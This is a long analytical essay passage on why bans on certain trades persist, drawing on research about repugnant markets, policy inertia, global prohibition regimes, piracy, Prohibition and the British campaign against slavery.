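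When Robert had to choose between two children, participants were less outraged if he thought for a long time (an average score of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). When the choice was between a child and money, they were more outraged if he thought for a long time (4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23). Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when he saved Johnny without hesitating, and highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then chose the money. Participants were also more willing to help an organ-donation campaign after reading that he had thought hard about the money, even if he then saved the child.

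The participants rated imaginary people and said what they intended to do, so the results don't show how voters would treat a real politician. But they suggest how a ban could last regardless of its merits. A senator who publicly asks whether kidney donors should receive $50,000 could lose support for considering the idea, even if she later votes against it. Her colleagues would then have a reason to avoid the subject, and the evidence for and against the ban would go unexamined.

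The taboo is less rigid than this suggests. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they had found outrageous when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An advocate of kidney sales could present the choice as one between patients dying on dialysis and donors taking a small surgical risk, and barely mention money. The level of opposition also doesn't show why people object. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a post about this research on the blog Bet On It, reports that 90 per cent of those surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoptions. That figure could include both people who would change their minds if they learned that sellers did well and people who would not.

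### Whether money can make a permitted act wrong

Many of these bans apply only when money is involved. In *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski reject arguments from the symbolism of money and defend the principle that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. This implies that if a woman may give a stranger her kidney, she may also sell it, so long as the sale involves no separate wrong such as fraud. The principle does not allow murder for hire, since nobody may commit murder for free. If the principle is true, anyone who praises the gift but condemns the sale is reacting to the money and needs to find some other fault in the sale.

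Some counterexamples involve people with official duties. A judge may find for the plaintiff for free but may not take the plaintiff's money to do so. Brennan and Jaworski's defenders could answer that the judge may not do favours for free either, because he has a duty to decide on the merits. But it still seems corrupt if the judge charges a plaintiff who deserves to win $500 for the verdict he would have given anyway. The best answer is probably that a judge has undertaken not to take money from the parties, because a judge who did would soon have reasons to decide badly. That is a good reason, but it comes from the judge's office and would not apply to someone selling a kidney. It might apply to voters, if voting is also a kind of public office.

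Blackmail is harder to explain. Suppose a man learns that his neighbour is having an affair. He is free to tell the neighbour's wife or to keep quiet. But if he offers to keep quiet for $1,000, he commits a crime. He has no official duty to betray, and the neighbour might welcome the offer. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed many reasons why blackmail is wrong, such as that it uses someone else's secret as leverage or rewards snooping, but they have not agreed on one. Yet almost nobody concludes that blackmail should be legal. So payment can apparently turn two permitted acts into a wrong one, even when people cannot agree on the reason.

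The principle therefore seems false as a universal rule, but it is useful as a challenge because defenders of a ban must explain why payment makes a difference. Public duty and inequality are plausible explanations for votes. The explanations for kidneys are more disputed, so the sceptic has a stronger case for suspecting that disgust sustains that ban.

### Bans that fell

Each surviving ban has defenders with serious arguments, but so did bans that fell, and many people also found the trades they had prohibited disgusting. If a supposed cause of survival was just as common among the bans that fell, it can't be the whole explanation. Someone who studies only the surviving bans may miss this and conclude that the arguments kept them in place.

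Medieval Christian teaching condemned any charge for a loan, however small, as usury. Theologians then allowed lenders to claim compensation for losses that a loan had caused them, and many later extended this to profits they could have made by using the money elsewhere. Since a merchant with spare cash can nearly always find another use for it, this exception could cover most commercial loans. England's Parliament permitted interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, withdrew the permission in 1552 and tolerated interest again from 1571. People went on condemning usury, but the word came to mean excessive interest. Roth notes that the old repugnance persists in American states' limits on interest rates and in the common reading of Islamic law as prohibiting all interest.

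The definition of the offence narrowed, and a defender of the merit explanation can say that a justified ban should change in this way. The teaching made most sense when a poor man borrowed from a richer neighbour to feed his family, and much less when one merchant borrowed from another to buy cloth. Limits on interest still protect the poor borrower. But the wider ban had lasted for centuries, far longer than the American ban on organ sales has so far, and it covered many harmless loans.

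In the early nineteenth century many Americans thought life insurance indecent because it put a price on a life and bet on when it would end. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, whose history of the business Roth cites, argued that insurers overcame this objection by presenting a policy as the duty of a good husband and father. The contract was much the same, but a man who bought one was now seen as providing for his widow. Tetlock found that a similar redescription could make a taboo trade acceptable.

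The meaning people attached to the purchase changed in this case, as Brennan and Jaworski would have predicted. The law kept a narrower rule that anyone who takes out a policy must have an *insurable interest* in the insured person's life, such as dependence on that person's income. In a 1911 case, Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that a stranger who took out a policy would have "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end", but he upheld the sale of an existing policy by a man who needed money for an operation. Insurance companies still lobby against investors who buy policies from the dying. Roth suspects that the companies may be using other people's repugnance to protect their profits, so a ban can also last because someone benefits from the disgust.

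**Sports betting.** A 1992 federal law stopped most American states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey wanted to allow it at casinos and racetracks, and in 2018 the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. The majority held that Congress may regulate betting itself but may not order state legislatures to keep it illegal. The decision did not depend on the old objection that betting tempts athletes to cheat. Most states have since legalized sports betting.

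Bans on sports betting were lifted even though the case against it was as good as before, or better. Roth told The New Bazaar that people can now bet by phone during a game, for example on whether a player will make his next free throw. This seems more addictive than betting on the result, and it gives gamblers more ways to corrupt a player. The National Basketball Association banned Jontay Porter, who had feigned illness to leave a game early so that bets on his low score would pay. Roth does not want to restore the blanket bans, which never stopped sports betting, but he would require apps to let gamblers limit their own losses. Some legislators have been stricter with a related trade. Reason reports that in 2026 Minnesota made it a felony to host a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes of events.

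None of these bans fell because someone refuted the main objection to the trade. That supports the sceptic, since it suggests that a ban's survival may not depend on the strength of the arguments for it. But the cases also suggest that disgust is not a complete explanation, because people found usury and life insurance repugnant too, and the bans on them still fell. In all three cases, many ordinary customers wanted the trade, and businesses or governments stood to profit from it. Disgust may sustain a ban only while demand is rare or badly organized, though three cases are too few to establish this.

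### Laws that last without much support

A law can also stay in force because nobody gets round to repealing it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how often this happens in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900, using a *regression discontinuity design*, which here means comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5 per cent, so which one passes is close to chance. If the measures that passed are more likely to be in force decades later, the difference must come from having passed.

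He found that passing raised the chance that a policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points, even 100 years later. By then, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. He found no sign that voters liked the laws more after passing them. The explanation that best fitted was that people stopped paying attention once the campaign ended.

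Many of the measures that barely failed passed within a few decades. But those that had barely passed the first time remained much more likely to be law, so an old law may be in force mainly because its supporters won a close vote a century ago.

This is good evidence that a policy's age alone is a poor guide to its merit, but it is weaker evidence about the bans on selling votes, organs and people. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more public interest, and people have argued about kidney sales for decades. Congress reopened the organ law in 2007 to exempt swaps and left the ban on payment in place, which is hard to explain by forgetfulness. Inertia preserves permissions as well as prohibitions, so it cannot explain why so many countries banned the same trades in the first place. Those countries must have had something in common at the start,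 whether a good reason or a shared disgust.

### Reasons people cannot state

Defenders of the bans can accept much of this and still deny that disgust is mere prejudice. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in a 1997 essay against human cloning that repugnance can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. Moral reactions might resemble grammar in this respect. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. On this view, opponents of kidney sales who lose an argument but keep their conclusion may be right and bad at explaining why.

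Roth notes that most of the arguments for letting a well-informed adult sell a kidney would in principle also let her sell an eye, an arm or even her heart, if the price were high enough. Many people who accept the arguments for kidneys will recoil at the sale of an arm. Their recoil may be a mistake, or it may be a sign that the arguments left something out, which would be a reason for caution about lifting the ban. Similarly, it would be unwise to legalize blackmail merely because theorists have not settled what is wrong with it.

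Tetlock and colleagues also give a reason why it can be sensible to refuse to think about a price. Some commitments partly consist in not making certain comparisons. A father who works out how much money he would take for his daughter, and then turns down an offer because it is too low, has already failed her in some way. The participants who thought worse of Robert for hesitating may have judged his character accurately. But this defence works better for parents and friends than for legislators, who have to decide how much to spend on saving a life when they set hospital budgets.

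The larger difficulty is that stable disgust has supported bad bans as well as good ones. Roth's example in 2007 was the ban on same-sex marriage. The repugnance behind it had lasted since at least biblical times, but a Massachusetts court ended the ban quite suddenly. Reason reports that fewer than 30 per cent of Americans favoured such marriages even into the 1990s, and that fewer than 30 per cent now oppose them. In 1990 a defender of the ban could have said that the disgust reflected a reason nobody could state. Most Americans have since seen such marriages for themselves and come to disagree.

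A reaction is therefore stronger evidence if people have been free to question it. If people punish anyone who weighs the alternatives, as Tetlock's participants did, a reaction can last a long time without being tested. Transplant surgeons have probably had to think about kidney sales more than most people. Roth cites an informal poll at a meeting of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, in which a majority were willing to consider a trial of compensation for donors. A member of a Chicago group on transplant ethics told him that nearly everyone feels repugnance for the first ten seconds. After more thought, some people came to favour a market, while others stayed opposed for deeper reasons.

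## The view that bans last where breaking them is hard

Some scholars think a ban lasts when the forbidden act is hard to commit, hard to hide or easy to do without. If the act is easy, they think the ban will fail, however good the reasons for it and however disgusting people find the trade. Roth pointed to people's attitudes to explain why heroin is easier to buy than a murder, but the two trades also differ in practical ways. A heroin dealer and his customer both want the sale to go through, so neither will call the police. A murder leaves a body and usually a family who want the killer caught.

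### From accepted practice to worldwide crime

The best-known account of this kind is *Global prohibition regimes*, by the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990). Nadelmann asked how states came to outlaw piracy, slavery, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and several other activities almost everywhere, and why only some of these bans worked. He argues that states join forces against an activity partly because a state acting alone, or with one neighbour, cannot police crimes that cross borders, and partly for moral and emotional reasons, including religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others. So Nadelmann accepts that good reasons and disgust can both put a ban in place, but he doesn't think they are enough to make it work.

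Most of these bans, Nadelmann argues, develop in four or five stages:

1. Most societies accept the activity under certain conditions, and governments often take part in it.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" redefine it as an evil, and it gradually becomes illegitimate for governments to take part.
3. Campaigners press all states to make it a crime and to sign treaties against it.
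4. Police in much of the world enforce laws against it, and international bodies coordinate their work.
5. The activity becomes rare and survives only on a small scale in obscure places.

Piracy went through all five stages, as did the Atlantic slave trade after a long British campaign against it. Drug trafficking has never got past the fourth. Nadelmann argues that reaching the last stage depends mainly on the nature of the crime and how well police and courts can deal with it. Pirates and slave traders needed ocean-going ships, which warships could find and board, while heroin can be smuggled in a suitcase.

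### Why the drug ban stalled

According to Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, in *Change is Possible*, opiates were legal almost everywhere until the late nineteenth century, and until 1961 the drug treaties aimed mainly to regulate the trade. That year, governments agreed on a convention meant to end opium production within 15 years and cocaine and cannabis production within 25. But according to Ekici (2016), in *Why Does The International Drug-Control System Fail?*, Afghan farmers grew poppies on 64,000 hectares in 1998 and on 224,000 in 2014, when officials destroyed only about 1 per cent of the fields. Ekici had represented Turkey at many United Nations meetings on drugs, where delegates passed new resolutions each year and found little improvement the next.

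Drug bans failed in large part because suppliers moved or switched products. When governments put pressure on coca growers in Colombia, the fields there shrank, but production rose sharply in Peru and Bolivia. *Between Politics and Reason*, a book on drug policy, uses Nadelmann's term for this, the "push-down/pop-up" factor, and notes that the trade can move easily because it takes up so little space. American Heritage reported in the early 1990s that American police had some success against imported marijuana because the shipments were bulky, but domestic growers more than doubled their output of high-quality marijuana after 1985. Other suppliers switched to new drugs, and by Ekici's figures, the number of new psychoactive substances rose from 126 in 2009 to 450 in 2014.

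The ban also makes breaking it profitable. Opium poppies and coca grow easily in many regions, yet the Beckley Foundation (2016) cites an estimate that heroin sells for 30 times the price of gold by weight. It attributes the price to strong demand and to the scarcity the ban creates. If police seize half of a city's heroin and users will pay almost anything for what remains, that half may sell for more than the whole supply did before. Traffickers spend some of that money on bribes. In the worst-affected countries, Ekici writes, officers seize drugs mainly from traffickers who have not paid them enough. They also arrest weaker traffickers to convince the public that the state is fighting the trade.

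High prices keep some people from using drugs, so the ban hasn't failed completely. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports in *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009) that cocaine cost $9 a gram in Bolivia in 2005, about a tenth of the American price, while American output per person was 42 times higher. Relative to income, a gram was about four times as expensive for a Bolivian as for an American. UNODC argues that if the trade were legal, sellers would charge less in poor countries, as sellers of most goods do, and more people there would take cocaine. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, but it seems plausible. The ban probably reduces drug use, though it has come nowhere near Nadelmann's last stage.

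### A checklist

Nadelmann's account suggests a way to judge how hard it is to break any ban, including one on selling something. The checklist has six questions:

1. **Is the act visible?** Police can find a ship or a factory more easily than a still in a cellar or a calculation on a company's own computer.
2. **Does it need scarce equipment or skill?** If it does, police can watch the few people who have them. If anyone can do it at home, new offenders can replace those who go to prison.
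3. **Does someone have a reason to report it?** A robbed merchant will complain to the authorities, but a satisfied customer won't.
4. **Can people meet the demand in another way?** A ban is easier to obey if there is a legal product or service that does the same job.
5. **Do powerful actors gain by defecting?** To defect is to break the ban while others keep it. A government that shelters a forbidden trade can take the business that other countries have given up.
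6. **Is the line clear?** If people can't agree on what counts as a breach, offenders can claim to be on the right side of the line.

A ban is easier to keep when the answer to the question about powerful actors is no and the other answers are yes. The questions about visibility, equipment, reporting and demand come from Nadelmann, who thought that bans worked worst against acts that are easy to do and conceal, that few people report, and that meet a strong demand with no ready substitute. The question about powerful actors extends his point that states can greatly undermine a ban by refusing to conform, and also covers companies and officials. The question about the line comes from later research on how norms spread.

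The answers to the six questions can't be combined into a score, because nobody knows how much weight to give each one. A favourable answer to just one question may make little difference. Poppy fields are hard to hide because satellites can find them, but armed groups protect them, officials take bribes to leave them alone, and a farmer who loses one field can plant another the next year.

### How a norm spreads between states

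The checklist helps explain whether people obey a ban, but not why so many countries adopt the same one. Finnemore and Sikkink offer an explanation in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors, and argue that norms have a life cycle.

The cycle begins with *emergence*, when people called *norm entrepreneurs* try to persuade governments to accept a new standard. After a transformative experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention, which protected medical staff and the wounded in war. Norm entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work through, as Dunant did.

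If enough states accept the norm, others quickly adopt it in a *cascade*, often without much demand from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink think leaders do this to look legitimate, fit in with other states and be well thought of. The last stage is *internalization*, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people now discuss whether women should be allowed to vote or whether slavery is useful.

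Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point, after which it spreads rapidly, before about a third of all states have adopted it. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed, to adopt women's suffrage. Before 1930 no country had adopted it without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In the next twenty years about forty-eight more countries adopted it, some without such pressure. The campaign against landmines moved faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

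Which states join also matters. France and Britain produced landmines, so a ban without them would have achieved less, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was influential because of its moral standing. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join.

The one-third figure is only a rough pattern in past cases. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. They tentatively suggest that people come to take a widely accepted norm for granted through habit and through professions such as medicine and law. These professions train their members to value some things above others, and those members then staff governments and international bodies.

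They also collect other scholars' ideas about which norms succeed. One is that clear, specific norms do better than vague, complicated ones. Another, from Margaret Keck and Sikkink, is that campaigns do well when they concern legal equality or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if the harm follows quickly from its cause. This might explain why the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded internationally while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, did not. A whip injures a slave directly, but a drinker harms his children through a longer chain of events, such as losing his job and then failing to pay the rent. This idea also partly supports the view that bans last because they protect something real. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that the nature of the harm matters so much. He argues that chemical weapons, which states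 have singled out for prohibition, are no more terrible than other weapons.

The life cycle, unlike inertia, could explain how countries with very different histories came to forbid the same trades. If governments copy one another after a tipping point, many could adopt a ban without examining the reasons for it. The number of countries with a ban would then be weak evidence of its merit, as its age is.

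The number of countries that ban something also doesn't show how well people obey the ban. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the strength of a norm from changes in behaviour. The American government went on using landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which they take as evidence that it recognised the norm. Levine observed in *The Independent Review* that every country made it a crime to produce and sell cannabis, cocaine and opiates, except for limited medical uses. The trade flourished while these laws were in force everywhere, though a few countries have since legalised cannabis.

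### Piracy and alcohol

Piracy in the Atlantic had become rare by about 1730, after a campaign by Britain and other naval powers. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. The six questions have very different answers in the two cases.

| Question | Piracy in the 1720s | Alcohol in the 1920s |
|---|---|---|
| Visible? | Yes: the attacks had witnesses | Breweries were, but home stills and hip flasks were not |
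| Scarce equipment or skill? | Yes: an armed ship, a trained crew and a safe harbour | No: sugar, yeast and a pot would do |
| Someone to report it? | Yes: shipowners, insurers and the robbed crews | Seldom: buyer and seller were both satisfied |
| Demand met another way? | Mostly: lawful merchants sold the same goods | Poorly: soft drinks are not much like whisky |
| Powerful actors gain by defecting? | Less than before | Yes: bribed officials and foreign distillers |
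| Clear line? | Fairly: a government commission made a raid lawful | Partly: doctors could prescribe whisky, and churches could use wine |

England's treatment of pirates changed between 1580 and 1720 because the people who benefited from piracy changed. Pirates were as easy to see in 1580 as in 1720, and they had always needed ships. When Francis Drake came home in 1580 with a cargo of Spanish treasure, Elizabeth I took a large share and then knighted him. In the 1690s some governors of English colonies still protected pirates for money, and colonists bought the stolen goods. But as English trade grew, pirates cost English merchants more, and the government turned against them. It let courts in the colonies try pirates, offered pardons to those who surrendered, and hanged many who didn't.

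The line between piracy and lawful attacks also became clearer, though much later. Governments had long issued commissions to privateers, private ships that could lawfully attack an enemy's merchant ships in wartime. A privateer that kept attacking ships after the war ended was committing piracy, and victims couldn't always tell the difference. In 1856 the main European powers agreed to abolish privateering, so a private ship that robbed another could no longer use a commission as an excuse.

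Piracy has also returned where it became easier. After Somalia's government collapsed, pirates could hold captured ships off the coast for months while they negotiated ransoms. Although hardly anyone's opinion of piracy changed in these years, attacks became frequent from about 2008 and fell sharply after 2011, as more warships patrolled the area and merchant ships hired armed guards.

Prohibition was easy to break in nearly every way from the start. Sellers of grape concentrate warned customers not to leave it in a cupboard for three weeks, because it would turn into wine. Distillers in Canada and elsewhere supplied smugglers, which was legal in their own countries because temperance had never won wide support abroad. Americans probably drank less under Prohibition than before it, especially in the early years. But people broke the law openly in much of the country, and many enforcement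 officials took bribes.

The checklist explains this disobedience well, but it explains repeal less well. Heroin and cocaine get much the same answers as alcohol, yet the bans on them have lasted for decades. The difference seems to be political. Drinkers were numerous and respectable, and during the Depression the government wanted the tax revenue from alcohol. Heroin and cocaine users are fewer and have less influence. So how hard a ban is to break may predict whether people will obey it, but whether it remains law depends more on who wants it repealed.

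### Whether circumstances come first

People who want a ban can often make it harder to break. Britain's rulers did so when they gave up their share of the plunder and set up courts to try pirates. Other reformers introduced the secret ballot, which stopped vote buyers from checking how a bribed voter had voted. Perhaps, then, a ban lasts because people care enough about it to make it hard to break. We would still need to ask whether they care because of good reasons or because of disgust.

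Finnemore and Sikkink's work supports this objection. They describe norm entrepreneurs as calculating people who set out to change what others want, a process they call *strategic social construction*. For example, campaigners against "female circumcision" made little progress under that name because many people value male circumcision. They gained support after they began calling the practice mutilation and presenting it as violence against women. Sanchez Aviles and Ditry (2017), in *The global drug prohibition regime*, trace the drug ban to political decisions by a group of powerful states, including the United States. The same plant can be a legal crop or contraband depending on what governments decide.

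Nadelmann would reply that commitment and money matter but can't make up for a target that is hard to police. By Ekici's count, American governments spent more than $6 billion fighting drugs in Afghanistan after 2001, and the poppy fields still expanded. The Americans were not wholly committed, since some of their commanders relied on, and left alone, warlords who profited from opium. But even a more determined government would have had trouble suppressing a crop that grows in many countries and sells for so much. A legislature can't make poppies difficult to grow, though it can clarify a definition, reward informers or pay for a substitute within a few years.

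The reply is stronger for some of the six questions than for others. Reformers can usually do something about reporting, defection and unclear lines. They have less control over demand and the equipment an act requires, although Nadelmann notes that technology can change how vulnerable a crime is to policing. Lasting bans therefore seem to depend on both commitment and circumstances. Piracy declined when governments that had tolerated it decided to stop it, and they succeeded partly because pirates were easy to find and their victims complained.

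Nadelmann (1993), in *An Anti-Prohibition Article*, argued against the drug ban, although he wrote that most supporters of legalization did not want cocaine and heroin to be as available as alcohol and tobacco. His theory implies that drugs are unusually hard to suppress, which suited his case but does not make the theory wrong. He built it partly from the histories of piracy, slavery and drugs, so its success in explaining them is weak evidence for it. He did not build it to fit the bans on selling votes, kidneys and children, so they test it better, provided that we answer the six questions before looking at how well each ban has held.

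## Slavery: whether a ban can defeat a profitable trade

Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to free the slaves in its colonies in 1833. Historians have argued since the 1940s about whether slavery was still profitable at those dates. If it was, Britain gave up a very profitable business and stayed out of it, as a lasting ban requires. If slavery was already failing, Britain gave up little, and the ban's survival is weak evidence that bans can last when they go against people's interests.

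### Whether slavery had stopped paying

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition suited British business. He thought a century of growing sugar cane had exhausted the soil of the older islands and the planters' costs were rising. British manufacturers wanted cheap sugar and open markets, and the planters' protected trade was an obstacle to both. In his view, Parliament could listen to humanitarians because the planters no longer mattered much. Historians call this the *decline thesis*.

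Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure made the government commit a kind of economic suicide. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, collected figures that support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07.

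Most historians now side with Drescher about 1807. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that he had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but complained that he had not clearly separated profits from structural weakness. An estate can make good money in a given year even as its soil wears out and its owner goes into debt. David Eltis and David Richardson, leading experts on the Atlantic slave trade, accept Drescher's refutation, according to a later exchange in the same magazine. The dispute isn't quite over, because David Ryden argued in 2009 that planters faced a crisis of profitability by the early nineteenth century. Historians have recently taken more interest in Williams's claim that slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, but that claim could be true whether or not slavery was failing in 1807.

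British planters were losing ground by 1833, so the decline thesis looks stronger for that year's ban, but much of their decline was a result of the 1807 ban. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies, which could still import workers, rose by more than 210 per cent. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

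### What abolition cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Yearly average, per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Direct suppression: naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue the government no longer collected | 0.08 |
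| Business in slaves, and in goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to Britain's West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Carrying sugar by sea | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for people in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the row for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out because the row above it already includes goods sold to slave traders.

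Direct suppression made up less than 3 per cent of the total cost. Even with compensation and lost customs revenue, the government's losses came to only 0.22 per cent of national income. Most of the rest is business that British merchants, shippers and manufacturers would have done if the trade had continued. The total is uncertain because it depends on how fast the British colonies would have grown with a fresh supply of slaves. But even half that total would be far more than rich countries spend on foreigners for moral reasons. Their untied development aid, which the recipient need not spend on the donor's goods, averaged 0.23 per cent of national output from 1975 to 1996.

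About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly sailors and soldiers who caught diseases in West Africa. The campaign caused a war scare with the United States in 1841 and years of bad relations with France, where many suspected the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas.

People in Britain knew that acting against slavery cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, a protective duty that kept out foreign slave-grown sugar cost consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year, and Parliament debated that cost at length.

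### A minority with the deciding votes

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, but hardly any did anything about it. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* says many people learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and carried on as before. Kaufmann and Pape therefore ask what made some people willing to act and to pay.

Their answer begins with the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many Dissenters believed that God punishes whole nations for their sins, and that the loss of the American colonies in 1783 might be such a punishment. They also connected slavery with their own grievances. The Church of England, whose privileges kept them out of universities and public offices, owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Colonial planters harassed and sometimes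 killed Dissenting missionaries. The Dissenters saw ending slavery as part of reforming England, and those who expected God to ruin the country over slavery would not be swayed by the price of sugar.

The Dissenters were good at organising. In 1791–92 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. But only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition, and about as many firmly supported the West Indian planters, so the outcome depended on the other members. In 1806 and 1807 many of the aristocrats who ran the country wanted to look responsive to the public without giving more people the vote or lifting the restrictions on Catholics. Abolition was the easiest reform to concede because most of its effects would occur overseas.

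Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of deal a *saintly logroll*. In an ordinary logroll, two factions vote for each other's projects. Abolitionists could not trade votes this way because they agreed on little except slavery and would not compromise on that. In return for joining them, politicians got only a share of the credit for a popular cause.

After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were between 4 and 16 percentage points apart, so either could lose power by offending them. In 1841 the Whig government proposed ending the extra duties on foreign sugar. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took the abolitionists' side, 33 Whig members deserted, and the government fell. Parliament equalized the duties in 1846, when demand for cheap sugar had grown too strong to resist. But in 1850 it rejected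 an attempt by some members to withdraw the African patrols.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in support for keeping them. This only partly fits Kaufmann and Pape's account, in which the abolitionists were sincere but other politicians mostly went along because it was safer. Habit also helped keep the patrols going. The Foreign Office had had a Slave Trade Department since 1821, and by 1850 some members of Parliament argued that giving up would damage Britain's prestige.

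Kaufmann and Pape say they chose this case because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. That is a sensible way to look for a theory, but, as they also say, the same case can't then be used to test it. Britain shows that a country can pay this much to uphold a ban, but not that countries often will. Other countries at the time did less. France abolished slavery during its revolution and restored it in 1802. The United States banned slave imports from 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slave traders from using its flag. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against treating the British campaign as a model and concludes from it that liberal states should use force sparingly.

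### Changing the flag

The 1807 ban didn't stop the Atlantic trade. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic each decade, compared with 771,000 who arrived in the 1790s. Slave ships were easy enough for a navy to find, as Nadelmann's account requires. But in peacetime the Royal Navy had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so a slave trader could escape by sailing under another country's flag.

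Britain tried to close this gap one country at a time. It wanted treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships, set up joint courts to try the crews, and allowed the courts to condemn a ship fitted out for slaves even if it had none on board. Most of the slave-trading states promised to end the trade but refused these terms, and slave traders moved to whichever flags were still safe, often the American one. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but the searches angered the French so much that the two countries suspended the agreement in 1845. In the late 1840s, with about thirty British ships on patrol, the trade from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year. One cause was that Britain had equalized its sugar duties, giving Cuban and Brazilian planters a large new market for slave-grown sugar.

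The trade ended when the last big importers stopped admitting slaves. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce a ban it had accepted in 1826. The United States agreed to mutual searches of ships in 1862, and Cuba stopped imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British action with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the resulting network of treaties as one of the first that states were prepared to enforce militarily.

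The demand for cheap labour on plantations outlasted slavery too. From the 1830s until the First World War, recruiters sent more than a million Indians to British and other colonies on *indentures*, contracts that usually bound them to work for five years. The workers were paid and could leave when their contracts ended, but those who left early could go to prison.

### Revolt, compensation and war

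Slaves did a great deal to end slavery themselves, which an account centred on Parliament leaves out. In 1791 they rebelled in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, then the world's largest sugar producer. They and their allies fought off French, British and Spanish troops and in 1804 founded Haiti, where slavery was illegal. An essay about Williams on the website Bunk calls this the revolution that led to abolition, a view that the historian C. L. R. James developed in *The Black Jacobins* (1938). Its effects in Britain were mixed, because the revolt also removed British planters' main competitor, which made their slaves more profitable, and added to the fear of revolution that made conservatives oppose all reform in the 1790s.

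A later revolt did more to change British opinion. After slaves rebelled in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Dissenters who read about this in England saw people of their own faith under attack. The abolitionist Thomas Buxton told the Commons in 1832 that the colonies would face civil war unless Parliament freed the slaves. Slavery differs from the other banned trades because slaves can resist. Unlike a kidney, a slave can run away, fight back or burn the cane fields, so owners always had to pay for guards and risk losing everything.

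When Parliament freed the slaves, it paid their owners £20 million, which the government expected to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years. The slaves received nothing, and most had to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" until public protest ended that arrangement in 1838. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person. Compensation passed because the upper classes still dominated Parliament and did not want a precedent for taking property without payment. The money probably also made the ban safer, because owners who had taken it had less reason to fight. France made Haiti pay compensation too, although the Haitians had freed themselves. In 1825 it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, mainly for the former slaveholders.

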